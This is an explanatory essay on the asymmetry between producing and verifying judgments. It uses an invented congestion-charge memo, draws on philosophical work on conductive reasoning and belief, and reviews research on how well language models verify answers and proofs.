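# When Verifying a Judgment Means Forming One's Own

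## What it means to verify a judgment

To verify an answer is to find out whether it is right. Some answers take far less time to verify than to find. A hard sudoku can take an hour of trial and error to solve, but someone else can confirm the finished grid in a minute or so by checking that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. With a memo recommending a policy, however, a reader can check every line, find no mistake, and still not know whether the recommendation is a good one.

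The recommendation is a judgment: a verdict that somebody reached by weighing considerations for and against, where no rule fixes the weights. Weighing means deciding how much each consideration counts against the others. A teacher's mark for an essay is a judgment in this sense, and so is an editor's decision to publish it. (People who supervise AI systems call work of this kind a fuzzy task, one without clear evaluation criteria, on which reasonable experts may disagree.)

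The asymmetry is how much less work it takes to evaluate something than to produce it. If a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to evaluate, the asymmetry is nine hours. It collapses when verifying a judgment takes the same work as judging for oneself. Collapse depends on relative effort, so verifying can take a lot of work without the asymmetry collapsing. An auditor who spends a week on accounts that took a year to prepare still benefits from a large asymmetry, while a question that takes ten seconds to answer and ten seconds to verify has none.

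### The congestion-charge memo

Suppose an analyst writes a memo advising a city to charge drivers who enter its centre on weekdays. The city, the analyst and all the figures are invented. The memo contains:

- A sum. If 50,000 vehicles a day pay $6 each on 250 days, the charge brings in $75 million a year.
- A cited study. According to the analyst, researchers in another city measured a 15 percent fall in roadside nitrogen dioxide after a similar charge began.
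- A traffic forecast. Within two years of the charge, a fifth fewer vehicles will enter the centre.
- A weighing. The analyst concludes that cleaner air matters more than the burden on poorer drivers, who would give up a larger share of their income.

The analyst has also missed that some drivers will avoid the charge by going around the centre, which will move traffic into the suburbs.

The sum is like the sudoku, since anyone with a calculator can confirm it without a view on congestion charges. The citation is almost as easy to check, because a reader only has to find the study and see whether it reports 15 percent. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared how many tool calls, such as web searches, AI models used to find obscure facts and to verify proposed answers. Verifying took fewer calls on most of the research tasks, and the gap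 grew as the tasks got harder. But confirming that the study contains the figure is only a small part of what a council would want to know. It would also want to know whether the result would apply to a city with worse buses, and answering that already takes some judgment.

The forecast has a right answer, but nobody can look it up yet. It concerns what will happen if the city adopts the charge, so if the council votes no, there will never be an outcome to compare it with. The page gives a reader nothing to test about the suburban traffic, so she has to think of it herself.

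Weighing clean air against fairness is the part least like the sudoku. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to designing test tasks, suggests a rough test. Two experts who read a well-specified task should each be able to write a verification procedure, and any answer that passes one should pass the other. Two transport economists could do that for the revenue sum. But each would use their own weights for clean air and fairness, so a memo could pass one procedure and fail the other. *Good Benchmarks* tells designers to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun. That is sensible advice for benchmark designers, but a city council cannot drop a question just because grading the answer is subjective.

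### Certificates

The sudoku is easy to verify partly because its answer comes with a certificate, something that lets a reader confirm the answer with little effort. The filled-in grid is the certificate for the claim that the puzzle has a solution.

Computer scientists have worked the idea out in detail. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe programs that return a certificate with every output, so that the user need not trust the program or its author. Their first example concerns a network of points joined by lines. Is there a way to colour each point red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one? An ordinary program returns only a yes or a no. A certifying program returns something more:

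- With a yes, it supplies the colouring, and the user can go through the lines one at a time.
- With a no, it supplies a closed loop made of an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so in a loop of odd length the starting point would need to be both red and green.

The user has to understand why an odd loop proves that a network cannot be two-coloured, and McConnell and colleagues consider this understanding as important as the simplicity of the procedure. She does not have to know how the program found the loop, or why every network that cannot be two-coloured must contain one. They also prove that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can become certifying, in a weak sense, without becoming substantially slower.

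The memo doesn't meet that proviso, because a formal proof of correctness needs an exact statement of what counts as correct, and nobody has one for weighing clean air against fairness. The analyst could attach something like a certificate that assigns a weight to each and derives the conclusion that the charge should be adopted. A reader could follow every step of the derivation, but she would still have to decide whether the weights are right, which is the question she started with.

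### Wei's asymmetry of verification

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the general idea its best-known recent statement in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He defines "asymmetry of verification" as the idea that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His examples include Sudoku and the code behind a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although a layperson can quickly see whether the site works.

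Wei does not think that all tasks are like this. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes the same work as adding them. Some tasks even take longer to verify than to do. Checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, though it would take years to learn whether it benefits the general population. The traffic forecast in the memo, like the diet, takes longer to verify than to make.

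Checking code seems to require redoing the work in some cases but not in others. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses researchers who hand their work to AI agents, argues that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before she can judge it. Reconstructing means working through the question oneself and comparing the result with the work under review. If that were the only way to evaluate the script, checking it would be no easier than writing it.

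Preparation can often make a task easier to verify than to solve when it wasn't before, and this is perhaps the most useful part of Wei's account. Reading code for errors is tedious, but somebody who has written a good set of test cases can run any number of programs against them. Grading a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones is useful, but the checker still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

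*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measures how much reference answers help language models grade answers to hard mathematics problems. It compares the models' grades with the true results, using a score that corrects for chance and equals 1 at perfect agreement. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answers, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with them. The small model only had to check whether two expressions were equivalent, so it did not need to solve the problems.

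The way Chandak and colleagues chose their questions limits how far their results apply to policy memos. When they moved on to exam questions from many academic subjects, they kept only those specific enough to have a single correct answer. That left 493 of the 800 questions, and the numbers in law, psychology and history fell significantly. Their formal definition also assumes a well-defined set of correct answers, since verifying a response means determining whether it belongs to that set.

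A panel of experts could still write a model memo on the congestion charge in advance, as an answer key, and a clerk could compare the analyst's conclusion with theirs in a few minutes. The comparison would be quick because the panel had already done the weighing, and it would show only whether the analyst agrees with the panel. The first item on Wei's list of what makes a task verifiable is "objective truth", by which he means that everyone agrees what good solutions are. The weighing fails that condition, regardless of the speed or cost of checking.

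The asymmetry between producing an answer and verifying it can also shrink when questions have definite answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 language models on nine sets of problems, using some models to verify the answers of others. They measured the gain in accuracy from drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, and 80 percent of the answers that the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were higher on sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions of specialist science, social science and common knowledge. Lu and colleagues conclude that verifying an answer to the knowledge questions takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. Somebody who does not know which enzyme is involved, for example, gets little help from being shown a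 name. All nine sets had known right answers, so the result does not bear directly on weighing.

There is a well-known shortcut for verifying the product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), although Lu and colleagues write in the same study that there is none comparable to sudoku's. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a few random vectors will reveal a wrong product with high probability, with much less work than multiplying the matrices again. So if a reader or a language model sees no easy way to verify something, that is only weak evidence that none exists. Anyone who says that verifying a judgment requires making it again needs an argument for it.

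### Wentworth's reply

Before Wei's essay appeared, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth had objected to the broader slogan that verification is easier than generation. Much of the slogan's appeal comes from a class of problems that computer scientists call NP, roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Because these examples are selected for easy verification, they show only that, as Wentworth put it, "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

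His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Chandak and colleagues use a dartboard to help explain how this can happen. Hitting the board gets easier as the board gets bigger, but tracing its exact edge may be hard at any size. A producer can aim for the middle, while an evaluator has to judge every dart, including those near the edge. The number of correct answers doesn't by itself determine how hard evaluation is. There are infinitely many odd numbers, yet recognising one is easy because the boundary between odd and even is clear.

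One objection is that nobody in practice has to handle every possible program. A customer who asks for a program that halts, and receives one too tangled to follow, can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This seems right for programs, and it would work for much of the memo too, since the council can tell the analyst to set out the sum properly and give page numbers for the study. It is less clear what the council should ask for about the weighing, because the difficulty there has little to do with tangled presentation.

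Wentworth's later examples come closer to the memo. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* and the discussion beneath it, Wentworth (2024) considers a shopper who wants to know which fridge is best for him by his own long-term values. Suppose an AI gives him what looks like a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best. Wentworth argues that he still could not verify it, because he does not understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. The analyst's attached derivation has the same problem.

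One commenter in that discussion objected that the fridge has nothing to do with NP. Complexity theory deals with exactly specified problems that may need too much computation, but nobody can specify the fridge problem exactly, so no amount of computation would help. This is a good objection, and it counts against both sides, because Sudoku and the halting program are both exactly specified, so neither can settle what happens with the memo.

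Another objection concerns the meaning of the slogan that verifying is easier than producing. Wentworth believes that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he did not notice when he bought them, such as a desk and screen that slowly give him a sore neck. He concedes that some properties of a thing are usually easy to verify, but argues that these rarely include all the properties that matter. A commenter replied that this shows only that verifying is hard. Hidden faults in a fridge would count against the slogan only if building a better fridge were easier than noticing the faults.

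The commenter has the stronger argument about fridges, since almost nobody can build one. The argument fits the memo less well. The memo's sum and citation are easy to verify, but its recommendation could be wrong even if both are correct. Writing a recommendation also doesn't require a factory, so a reader who can determine how much clean air should count against the burden on poorer drivers could have written that part of the memo herself.

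### Three things short of a full verdict

Some researchers expect evaluation to stay easier than production even in work of this kind. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models in domains without exact answers, argues informally that producing something means searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating it does not. The difference should be larger in creative work, because the producer has to find something both good and new. In such domains, however, the evaluator judges quality only approximately. Choosing among outputs by that judgment raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is right.

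An evaluator can therefore be useful without verifying the judgment. She can check the work against a standard that she can apply without first reaching an overall verdict, as when she redoes the analyst's multiplication. She can rank two or more memos without saying whether any of them is good enough. Or she can spot a flaw, such as the missing suburban traffic, without saying what the right judgment would be.

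A council that had done all of this might still not know whether to adopt the charge, but it would know more than before. It then matters which of these tasks (checking, ranking or spotting flaws) still takes less work than producing the judgment.

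## The argument that verifying a judgment requires making it again

To check whether the analyst is right, a council member has to decide how much clean air counts against the burden on poorer drivers. The analyst had to decide the same thing, so the council member seems to be redoing the analyst's job. This suspicion can be stated precisely as an argument with four premises. Let p be the judgment under review, here that the city should adopt the congestion charge.

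1. To verify the judgment that p is to find out whether p.
2. Where p is a verdict on balance, finding out whether p takes weighing everything that bears on p, including what the author left out.
3. Nothing in the author's text can do that weighing for the reader.
4. Weighing everything and reaching a verdict is forming one's own judgment.

It follows that verifying a judgment requires forming one's own. All four premises are defensible, though premise 2 needs to be narrowed somewhat. But the conclusion doesn't settle how long this will take the reader, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think that verifying the memo is much less work than writing it.

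### Whether to believe it and whether it is true

Philosophers have an account of why Premise 1 holds, which begins with how people know their own opinions. In a posthumous 1982 book, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined being asked whether he expected a third world war. The question is about his opinion, yet he would answer it by thinking about the state of the world, not by inspecting his own mind. Neta's *The Puzzle of Transparency* quotes him as writing that he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as he would if asked whether there will be a war.

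Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because a person looks through the belief to what it is about. Richard Moran connected it with rationality in 2001. In his view, to believe something is to commit oneself to its truth, so a rational person should be able to report her belief about a subject by considering only that subject. In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler (2011) argues that Evans's "must" is too strong, because somebody might remember telling a friend that morning that he feared a world war was close, and work out from this what he believes.

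All of this concerns a person's own beliefs, while the council member is reading somebody else's. Alex Byrne notes, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), that the method works only in one's own case. Anyone who infers from a claim's truth that André believes it will often be wrong. Likewise, nobody could discover the analyst's opinion by studying traffic. But the council member already knows the analyst's opinion from the memo, and she wants to know whether to agree with it.

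Shah and Velleman (2005) argue in *Doxastic Deliberation* that the question whether to believe something inevitably gives way to the question whether it is true. If the president asserts that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener who wonders whether to believe it soon asks whether Iraq has the weapons. Assuming and imagining differ from believing in this respect, since a person can assume something for the sake of argument without settling whether it is true.

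Shah and Velleman's explanation is that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. They reject the simpler explanation that beliefs just tend to follow the evidence. Wishful thinking sometimes influences what people believe, so that tendency cannot be very strict, yet a person who asks herself what to believe considers only what is true, not whether the belief would be good for her. They apply the same standard to judgments. In their sense, a person judges when she mentally affirms something with the aim of getting its truth or falsity right, so telling herself a story does not count. If they are right, finding out whether the analyst's judgment is correct is the same as finding out whether the city should adopt the charge.

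A reader could, however, have the more modest aim of finding out whether the judgment is justified, leaving open whether it is true. The answers to these two questions can differ. Cohen (2022), in *You Cannot Judge an Argument by its Closure*, describes a derivation on a logic exam in which two invalid steps cancel out, so that the conclusion follows from the premises, though not by the steps given. Neta points out that a person can also accept that some evidence supports a claim, and that nothing defeats this evidence, while taking no position on the claim, because the evidence is too weak to demand belief. The council member might likewise find the analyst's reasoning respectable and stay neutral about congestion charges.

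That would be worth knowing, but the reader would not have verified the recommendation. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, holds that an argument is epistemically good to the extent that its premises warrant belief in its conclusion. The analyst's premises warrant belief in the recommendation only if cleaner air outweighs the burden on poorer drivers, so the reader still has to weigh the two. Asking about justification does save her some other work, because if she asks whether the analyst judged well on the considerations in the memo, she does not have to look for considerations that are missing from it.

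### Verdicts on balance

Missing considerations matter so much because many judgments rest on what the philosopher Carl Wellman called conductive reasoning. He described it in 1971, when writing about how people justify moral beliefs. In a conductive argument, one or more considerations support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and others may count against it. In one of Wellman's examples, a father has a free afternoon and a lawn that needs cutting, but he ought to take his son to the movies, because the film is ideal for children and will be gone tomorrow. Trudy Govier, in *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation*, showed that the same pattern is common well outside ethics, for example when critics interpret a novel or scientists choose between theories that do well on different criteria.

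Each reason in such an argument counts separately. If the film turned out to be staying for another week, it would still be ideal for children. A new reason can also overturn the conclusion, whereas the conclusion of a valid deductive argument follows from its premises whatever else one learns. If the son has a fever, everything in the case for going to the movies is still true, but he should stay at home.

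The analyst's recommendation could be reversed in the same way. Traffic going around the centre to avoid the charge might bring dirtier air to the suburbs where many of the poorer drivers live. If so, the charge could be a mistake even though every sentence in the memo is true. This is why Govier, in explaining how to assess a conductive argument, asks whether the stated reasons are relevant, how much support they give, and whether relevant factors that the arguer did not mention would outweigh them.

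Not everyone agrees that conductive arguments are a distinct kind. Possin (2016), in *Conductive Arguments*, maintains that some are ordinary inductive arguments and that others are just parts of what teachers call a position paper. Yu and Zenker (2019) place conductive arguments within a dialogue, because they think that considerations against a conclusion cannot be part of an argument for it. Premise 2 does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that a missing consideration can reverse a verdict. Possin's own view of rationality implies that it can. He describes the rational position on an issue as basically the one with the strongest reasons in its favour and the fewest or weakest criticisms against it, and some of those criticisms may not have occurred to the author.

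The analyst has spent days collecting considerations, and the reader can go through the list far more quickly than she could have compiled it. But she cannot tell from the list whether it is complete. The analyst may have stopped looking too early, or may have left out awkward points to persuade the council, and either way the memo could look just like one that omits nothing. So the reader has to search for omissions herself, which takes time even if she finds none. Her search should still be shorter than the analyst's, because she knows what the analyst found.

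The word "everything" in premise 2 causes a different problem. The analyst did not weigh everything that bears on the charge, and nobody could, so if verifying the recommendation took a complete search, it would be more work than making it. According to Possin, the most Wellman could suggest for testing a conductive argument was to expose it to unlimited criticism from people who think in the normal way, and a reader who did that could never say she had finished. A more plausible version of the premise would cover only considerations with a real chance of changing the verdict, but the amount of work would then depend on how sure the reader wants to be. This version also leaves out evidence about the analyst, such as how the same person's earlier recommendations turned out.

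### Why the analyst cannot do the weighing for the reader

Suppose the reader now has all the considerations that matter. The analyst has already weighed most of them, and it would be convenient for the reader to use the result. Govier discusses a passage in which the philosopher G. E. Moore did something similar to what the analyst does. Moore admitted two points against his view, offered one consideration for it that seemed to him plainly true, and made clear that he thought the one outweighed the two, but did not explain why. A reader of the passage learns which side Moore found stronger, but cannot tell from this whether he weighed them correctly. In Govier's account, people who argue like this "judge, and ask our audience to judge" that one side outweighs the other.

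The analyst might try to fill the gap by writing that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. The philosopher Hans Hansen has proposed that arguments with considerations on both sides contain a premise of this kind, which he calls the on-balance premise. Possin objects with a story by Lewis Carroll from 1895, in which a tortoise accepts two statements about a triangle but not that a certain conclusion follows from them. Achilles asks the tortoise to accept a third statement, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, then asks why the conclusion follows from all three. Achilles would need a fourth statement to answer, then a fifth, and so on for ever.

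Possin concludes that the extra premise is unnecessary for a reader who can see that the reasons support the conclusion, and no help to a reader who cannot. Adopting the recommendation because the memo's writer declares that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages would be blind acceptance. Hansen answers that an on-balance premise concerns one particular argument, so it is not a general rule of inference and starts no regress. This answer does not seem to work, because, as Possin replies, the statement that started Carroll's regress was also about one particular argument and one particular triangle.

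If the considerations were given numerical scores, a reader could check the addition, but she would still have to choose the scores. *Wellman and Govier on Weighing Considerations in Conductive Pro and Contra Arguments* (2010) gives an example with four strong reasons for a proposal, and five moderate and five weak reasons against it. If a strong reason scores 3, a moderate one 2 and a weak one 1, the proposal loses by 12 to 15. If the scores are 10, 5 and 2, it wins by 40 to 35. (The paper reports these two results the wrong way round, but the verdict does change.) The labels "strong", "moderate" and "weak" don't favour either set of scores, so the reader could not choose sensibly between them without deciding how much each consideration matters.

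Turning the argument into a deduction does not spare the reader from judging the case herself. Govier sets out Wellman's reasons for thinking so, using the argument that you should return a book because you promised to. Adding the premise that people should always keep their promises makes the argument valid, but that premise is false. The premise that people should keep their promises other things being equal may well be true, but the reader has to judge the case before she can know whether other things are equal in it. The derivation that the analyst might attach to the memo has the same problem.

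Wellman compared weighing reasons with judging how heavy objects are by lifting them in one's hands. He preferred this picture to that of a balance scale, which suggested to him that everyone could read the same result. If a person is unsure whether she has weighed the reasons correctly, he wrote, "there is nothing to do but think it through again". He admitted that even this is notoriously unreliable.

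However, the reader may not have to think the judgment through from the beginning. People can often recognise a good answer they would not have come up with, and a council member who reads how the analyst balanced clean air against fairness might simply see that the balance is right. Wellman's picture, from the same 2010 paper, gives this idea some support. In it, a band of about forty people all lift the same objects. They would soon agree roughly on which objects are heavy, making allowances for the strongest and the frailest among them. People in the same society may likewise agree roughly on which reasons are strong.

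The paper also describes a method Govier suggested for this in later work. The reader takes the general principle behind a reason and asks how wide its range of exceptions is. For example, cutting social costs is a weak reason for a practice, because people rightly accept such costs in many cases, such as schools for the blind. An analyst could help the reader by supplying comparisons of this kind. If the city has already banned wood fires to clean up the air, even though poorer households relied on them for heating, that is some evidence of how much weight it has given clean air in the past.

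Such comparisons can make weighing quicker, but the reader still has to do it. She has to decide whether wood fires are similar enough to cars, and whether the city was right to ban them. Then she has to combine the weights, a step on which the 2010 paper concedes that logic may have little to offer. Recognition is also harder to trust here than with a sudoku, where a wrong grid contains a repeated digit that anyone who looks can find. A wrong weighting has no such visible error, and good writing can make it look right. ICAR's *Conductive Argument*, an entry by a French linguistics laboratory, observes that, given the same reasons, the advantages may outweigh the disadvantages for one speaker and not for another, so two council members could each recognise a different weighting as the right one.

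So it seems correct that readers of the memo must weigh the considerations themselves. But the objection still matters, because if recognition is even fairly reliable, they will need less time to do this than the analyst did.

### Same question, same competence, same cost

Premise 4 looks the safest of the four. According to Shah and Velleman, reasoning that aims at a correct answer to the question whether p counts as deliberating about whether to judge that p, even if the person never set out to form an opinion. Gertler makes a related point about Evans's method. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining and you look out of the window, you may form a belief you did not have when you heard the question. She compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. Likewise, a council member who weighs everything only to vet the memo will end up with a view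 about the charge unless she remains undecided, in which case she has not verified the recommendation.

She may also have had a view before she opened the memo. Byrne observes that people often report a belief without deliberating, because their minds are already made up. He knew that he believed Barack Obama was born in Hawaii without considering the evidence again. A council member who studied congestion charges last year and reached a judgment can compare it with the analyst's in a minute. She has formed her own judgment, as the argument requires, but she did so before reading the memo.

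People take the conclusion to imply more than it does. Premise 1 is as true of sudoku as of the memo, because verifying that a grid solves the puzzle means finding out whether it does. Someone who confirms the grid even forms her own judgment that it is correct, in Shah and Velleman's broad sense of "judgment", but she needs only a fraction of the solver's time. So verifying an answer can take far less time than finding it, even when the verifier has to answer the question for herself.

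When people claim that verifying a judgment means making it again, they could have any of these in mind:

- **Same question.** The reader has to settle whether p, which is what the author claimed to have settled.
- **Same competence.** The reader needs the abilities that would have let her make the judgment herself.
- **Same cost.** Verifying the judgment takes the reader as much work as making it would.

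Only the claim about effort amounts to collapse. The claim about the question follows from premise 1 alone, so it holds for sudoku. The claim about competence is stronger and fails for sudoku, because a person who could never solve a hard puzzle can still confirm its solution.

For the memo, the four premises together imply a restricted version of the claim about competence. If reading the analyst's text can't replace weighing clean air against fairness, the reader must be able to weigh them herself. She must also know enough about traffic to think of the drivers who will go around the centre, whom the analyst overlooked. But she doesn't need every skill that went into the memo. She can confirm that a study reports a 15 percent fall in nitrogen dioxide without being able to measure nitrogen dioxide.

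The premises do not establish that verifying a judgment takes as long as making it, because they concern the competence a reader needs and none of them mentions time. The argument would also need the premise that a competent reader works no faster than the author did. That may be true of only some judgments, depending on what steps the work involves.

### The memo in hours

Suppose the analyst spent 24 hours gathering considerations and evidence, 6 hours on calculations and 10 hours on weighing, which makes 40 in all. The reader's hours, which are also invented, might look like this:

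| What the reader does | Hours | Total so far | Analyst's 40 hours against the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the memo | 2 | 2 | |
| Checks what it states | 3 | 5 | 8 to 1 |
| Searches for omissions | 12 | 17 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Weighs everything afresh | 10 | 27 | 1.5 to 1 |

A reader who stops after checking the sum, the citation and the other stated facts has spent an eighth of the analyst's time, an asymmetry of 35 hours, but does not yet know whether the city should adopt the charge. If she does everything the argument requires, she forms her own judgment, and the asymmetry shrinks to 13 hours but does not collapse.

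The search for omissions affects the ratio more than any of the reader's other tasks. Without it she would spend 15 hours, and the ratio would be 2.7 to 1. The same ratio applies to a reader who asks only whether the analyst judged well on the considerations in the memo. If she had to search for 24 hours, as long as the analyst spent gathering, she would spend 39 hours in total and save almost no time. The time she spends weighing affects the ratio slightly less. The ratio would be 2.4 to 1 without any weighing and 1.1 to 1 if the weighing took twice as long. If she could recognise a good weighting in 2 hours instead of working one out in 10, the ratio would be 2.1 to 1.

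The time the analyst spends gathering evidence matters at least as much as any of these. If the gathering had taken only 12 hours, and the reader's search still took 12, the ratio would fall to about 1 to 1. But the two times would probably rise and fall together, because both depend on how hard it is to find out what a congestion charge does to a city. The assumption to question is therefore that the reader's search takes half as long as the analyst's gathering.

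Weighing makes the memo very different from a sudoku, and premises 3 and 4 both concern it. But it took only a quarter of the analyst's time, so a reader who repeats all of it can still save a lot of time, as long as she doesn't have to repeat the gathering too.

Verifying some judgments requires making them again. Suppose a teacher reads an essay for 20 minutes and then takes 10 minutes to decide on a mark. Nearly everything that bears on the mark is in the essay, so a colleague who wants to verify it has little to look for elsewhere. But she has to read the same pages and weigh the same strengths and faults, so she has no reason to expect that verifying the mark will take less than the half hour the teacher spent on it.

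## Whether evaluators work out their own answer first

A colleague who wants to verify the teacher's mark could reconstruct the judgment by reading the essay and settling on her own mark before looking at the teacher's. She could also keep the teacher's mark in front of her while she reads and ask whether it seems about right. The four premises imply that she has to do her own weighing either way, but in practice people don't always do so, and an easier method may work well enough.

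Language models are the easiest evaluators to study, because researchers can have them write out their reasoning before each verdict, many thousands of times. (The written reasoning may not be a full record of how the model reached the verdict.)

### Models that solve the problem again

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models each attempt every one of 4,444 problems 64 times. The problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The same models then read a sample of the attempts, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible, and judged each one correct or incorrect without seeing the right answer.

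Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the given solution with their own. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour that Alice gave him, so the answer is 1/3. A small model solved this correctly. The verifier, OpenAI's GPT-4o, noted that Bob had six balls to choose from, but decided that the answer should be 1/5 and rejected the solution.

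To find out how common such cases were, the researchers had another model read GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. This figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4o works out its own solution, because it leaves out every case in which GPT-4o solved the problem correctly. The other model may also have misread some verdicts, and a mistake in GPT-4o's solution may not have caused the rejection.

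Separate evidence comes from hard three-option reasoning problems, on which verifiers scored below 50 percent, worse than tossing a coin. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that verifiers work out their own answer and accept only answers that match. If a verifier's own answer is always wrong, it will reject every right answer and accept about half of the wrong ones, since there are only two wrong options. Averaged over right and wrong answers, its verdicts will be correct 25 percent of the time. A verifier that only looked for flaws in the author's steps would have no obvious reason to score below 50 percent.

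Even so, verifying took less work than solving. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, GPT-4o produced an average of 482 tokens (words or parts of words) when it solved a problem, and 193 when it verified a smaller model's solution. Filtering the smaller model's answers this way gave 95.4 percent accuracy, about the same as the 95.2 percent GPT-4o achieved by solving the problems itself. So a verifier can form its own view of the answer and still use less than half as many tokens as it would to solve the problem, at least when it has someone else's written steps to follow.

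### Evaluators who cannot answer the question

If verifiers rely on their own answers, they should do badly on questions they can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Analysts with finance degrees graded 1,200 answers by six models, and five of the models graded the same answers. The table gives each model's agreement with the analysts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

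| Judge | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer | Questions it could not answer, with a correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

All five judges did only slightly better than chance on questions they could not answer. Giving them a correct answer written by a person sharply raised agreement for every judge, so not knowing the answer seems to have been the main obstacle, though these questions may also have been harder and led to subtler mistakes. Supplying GPT-4o's own wrong answer as the key did not help (0.13).

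The middle column of the table shows little sign that the judges could recognise right answers they could not produce. People can often pick a name from a list when they can't recall it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats this difference between recall and recognition as one source of the gap between producing and verifying in language models. Recognition may work better for single facts, and most of the questions here called for several steps of calculation as well as knowledge.

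Krumdick and colleagues found that giving judges a slightly wrong answer key could be worse than giving them none, because the judges used it to mark down correct answers. Wrong keys are not rare. In the mathematics and reasoning part of a popular benchmark, a language model wrote all 40 reference answers, and 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

These results fit the idea that verifiers reconstruct, but another finding fits it less well. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. For questions with a single right answer, this shouldn't happen to a verifier that works independently. If a model can solve 80 percent of a set of problems, it could solve each one itself and accept only the answers that match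 its own. Its verdicts would be correct on at least those 80 percent, and on some of the others by luck. A model that does worse than this would improve by finishing its own solution before looking at the one it is checking.

Something in the solution is presumably misleading these verifiers. In the ICLR paper, they were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and poor at noticing a small error in a solution that was otherwise right. Zhou and colleagues found that how often a verifier catches errors depends heavily on which model wrote the solution. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Both models were given the same problems, so the drop isn't due to harder questions. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make arithmetic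 errors, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to the wrong answer.

If a verifier had worked out its own answer, the smoothness of the author's reasoning would not affect its judgment. Zhou and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before evaluating the solution, and the trend remained. But the author's solution was in the same prompt, so the verifier could still have followed it.

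The verifier could also have made the author's mistake on its own, since a problem that misleads a strong author is likely to mislead a verifier too. In their study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that verification helps less when the solver and verifier are more alike, and that models gain more from verifying the answers of other model families than those of their own. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, so shared mistakes probably account for some of the drop from 68 to 17 percent. They can't easily account for all of it, because nearly every verifier in the study, whatever its family, was worse at detecting the errors of stronger authors.

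### Newer models and questions without an answer key

GPT-4o and the other models in these experiments are old for the field, and researchers chose the questions because they had known answers. Newer models are better verifiers, though some of the same problems remain. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models proofs of Olympiad problems that human experts had already graded. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of incorrect proofs it rejects, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. The models' average scores ranged from 76.6 percent to 87.7 percent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest.

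When the models accepted a bad proof, they often either repeated the author's faulty reasoning or supplied a missing argument themselves without mentioning the gap. In the second case, the verifier's own reasoning may be good, but it doesn't show that the author's proof works, because a theorem can be true even when a proof of it fails. A council member who already has good reasons for a congestion charge could make the same mistake by reading them into the analyst's memo. Naik and colleagues found a remedy, which was to ask the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

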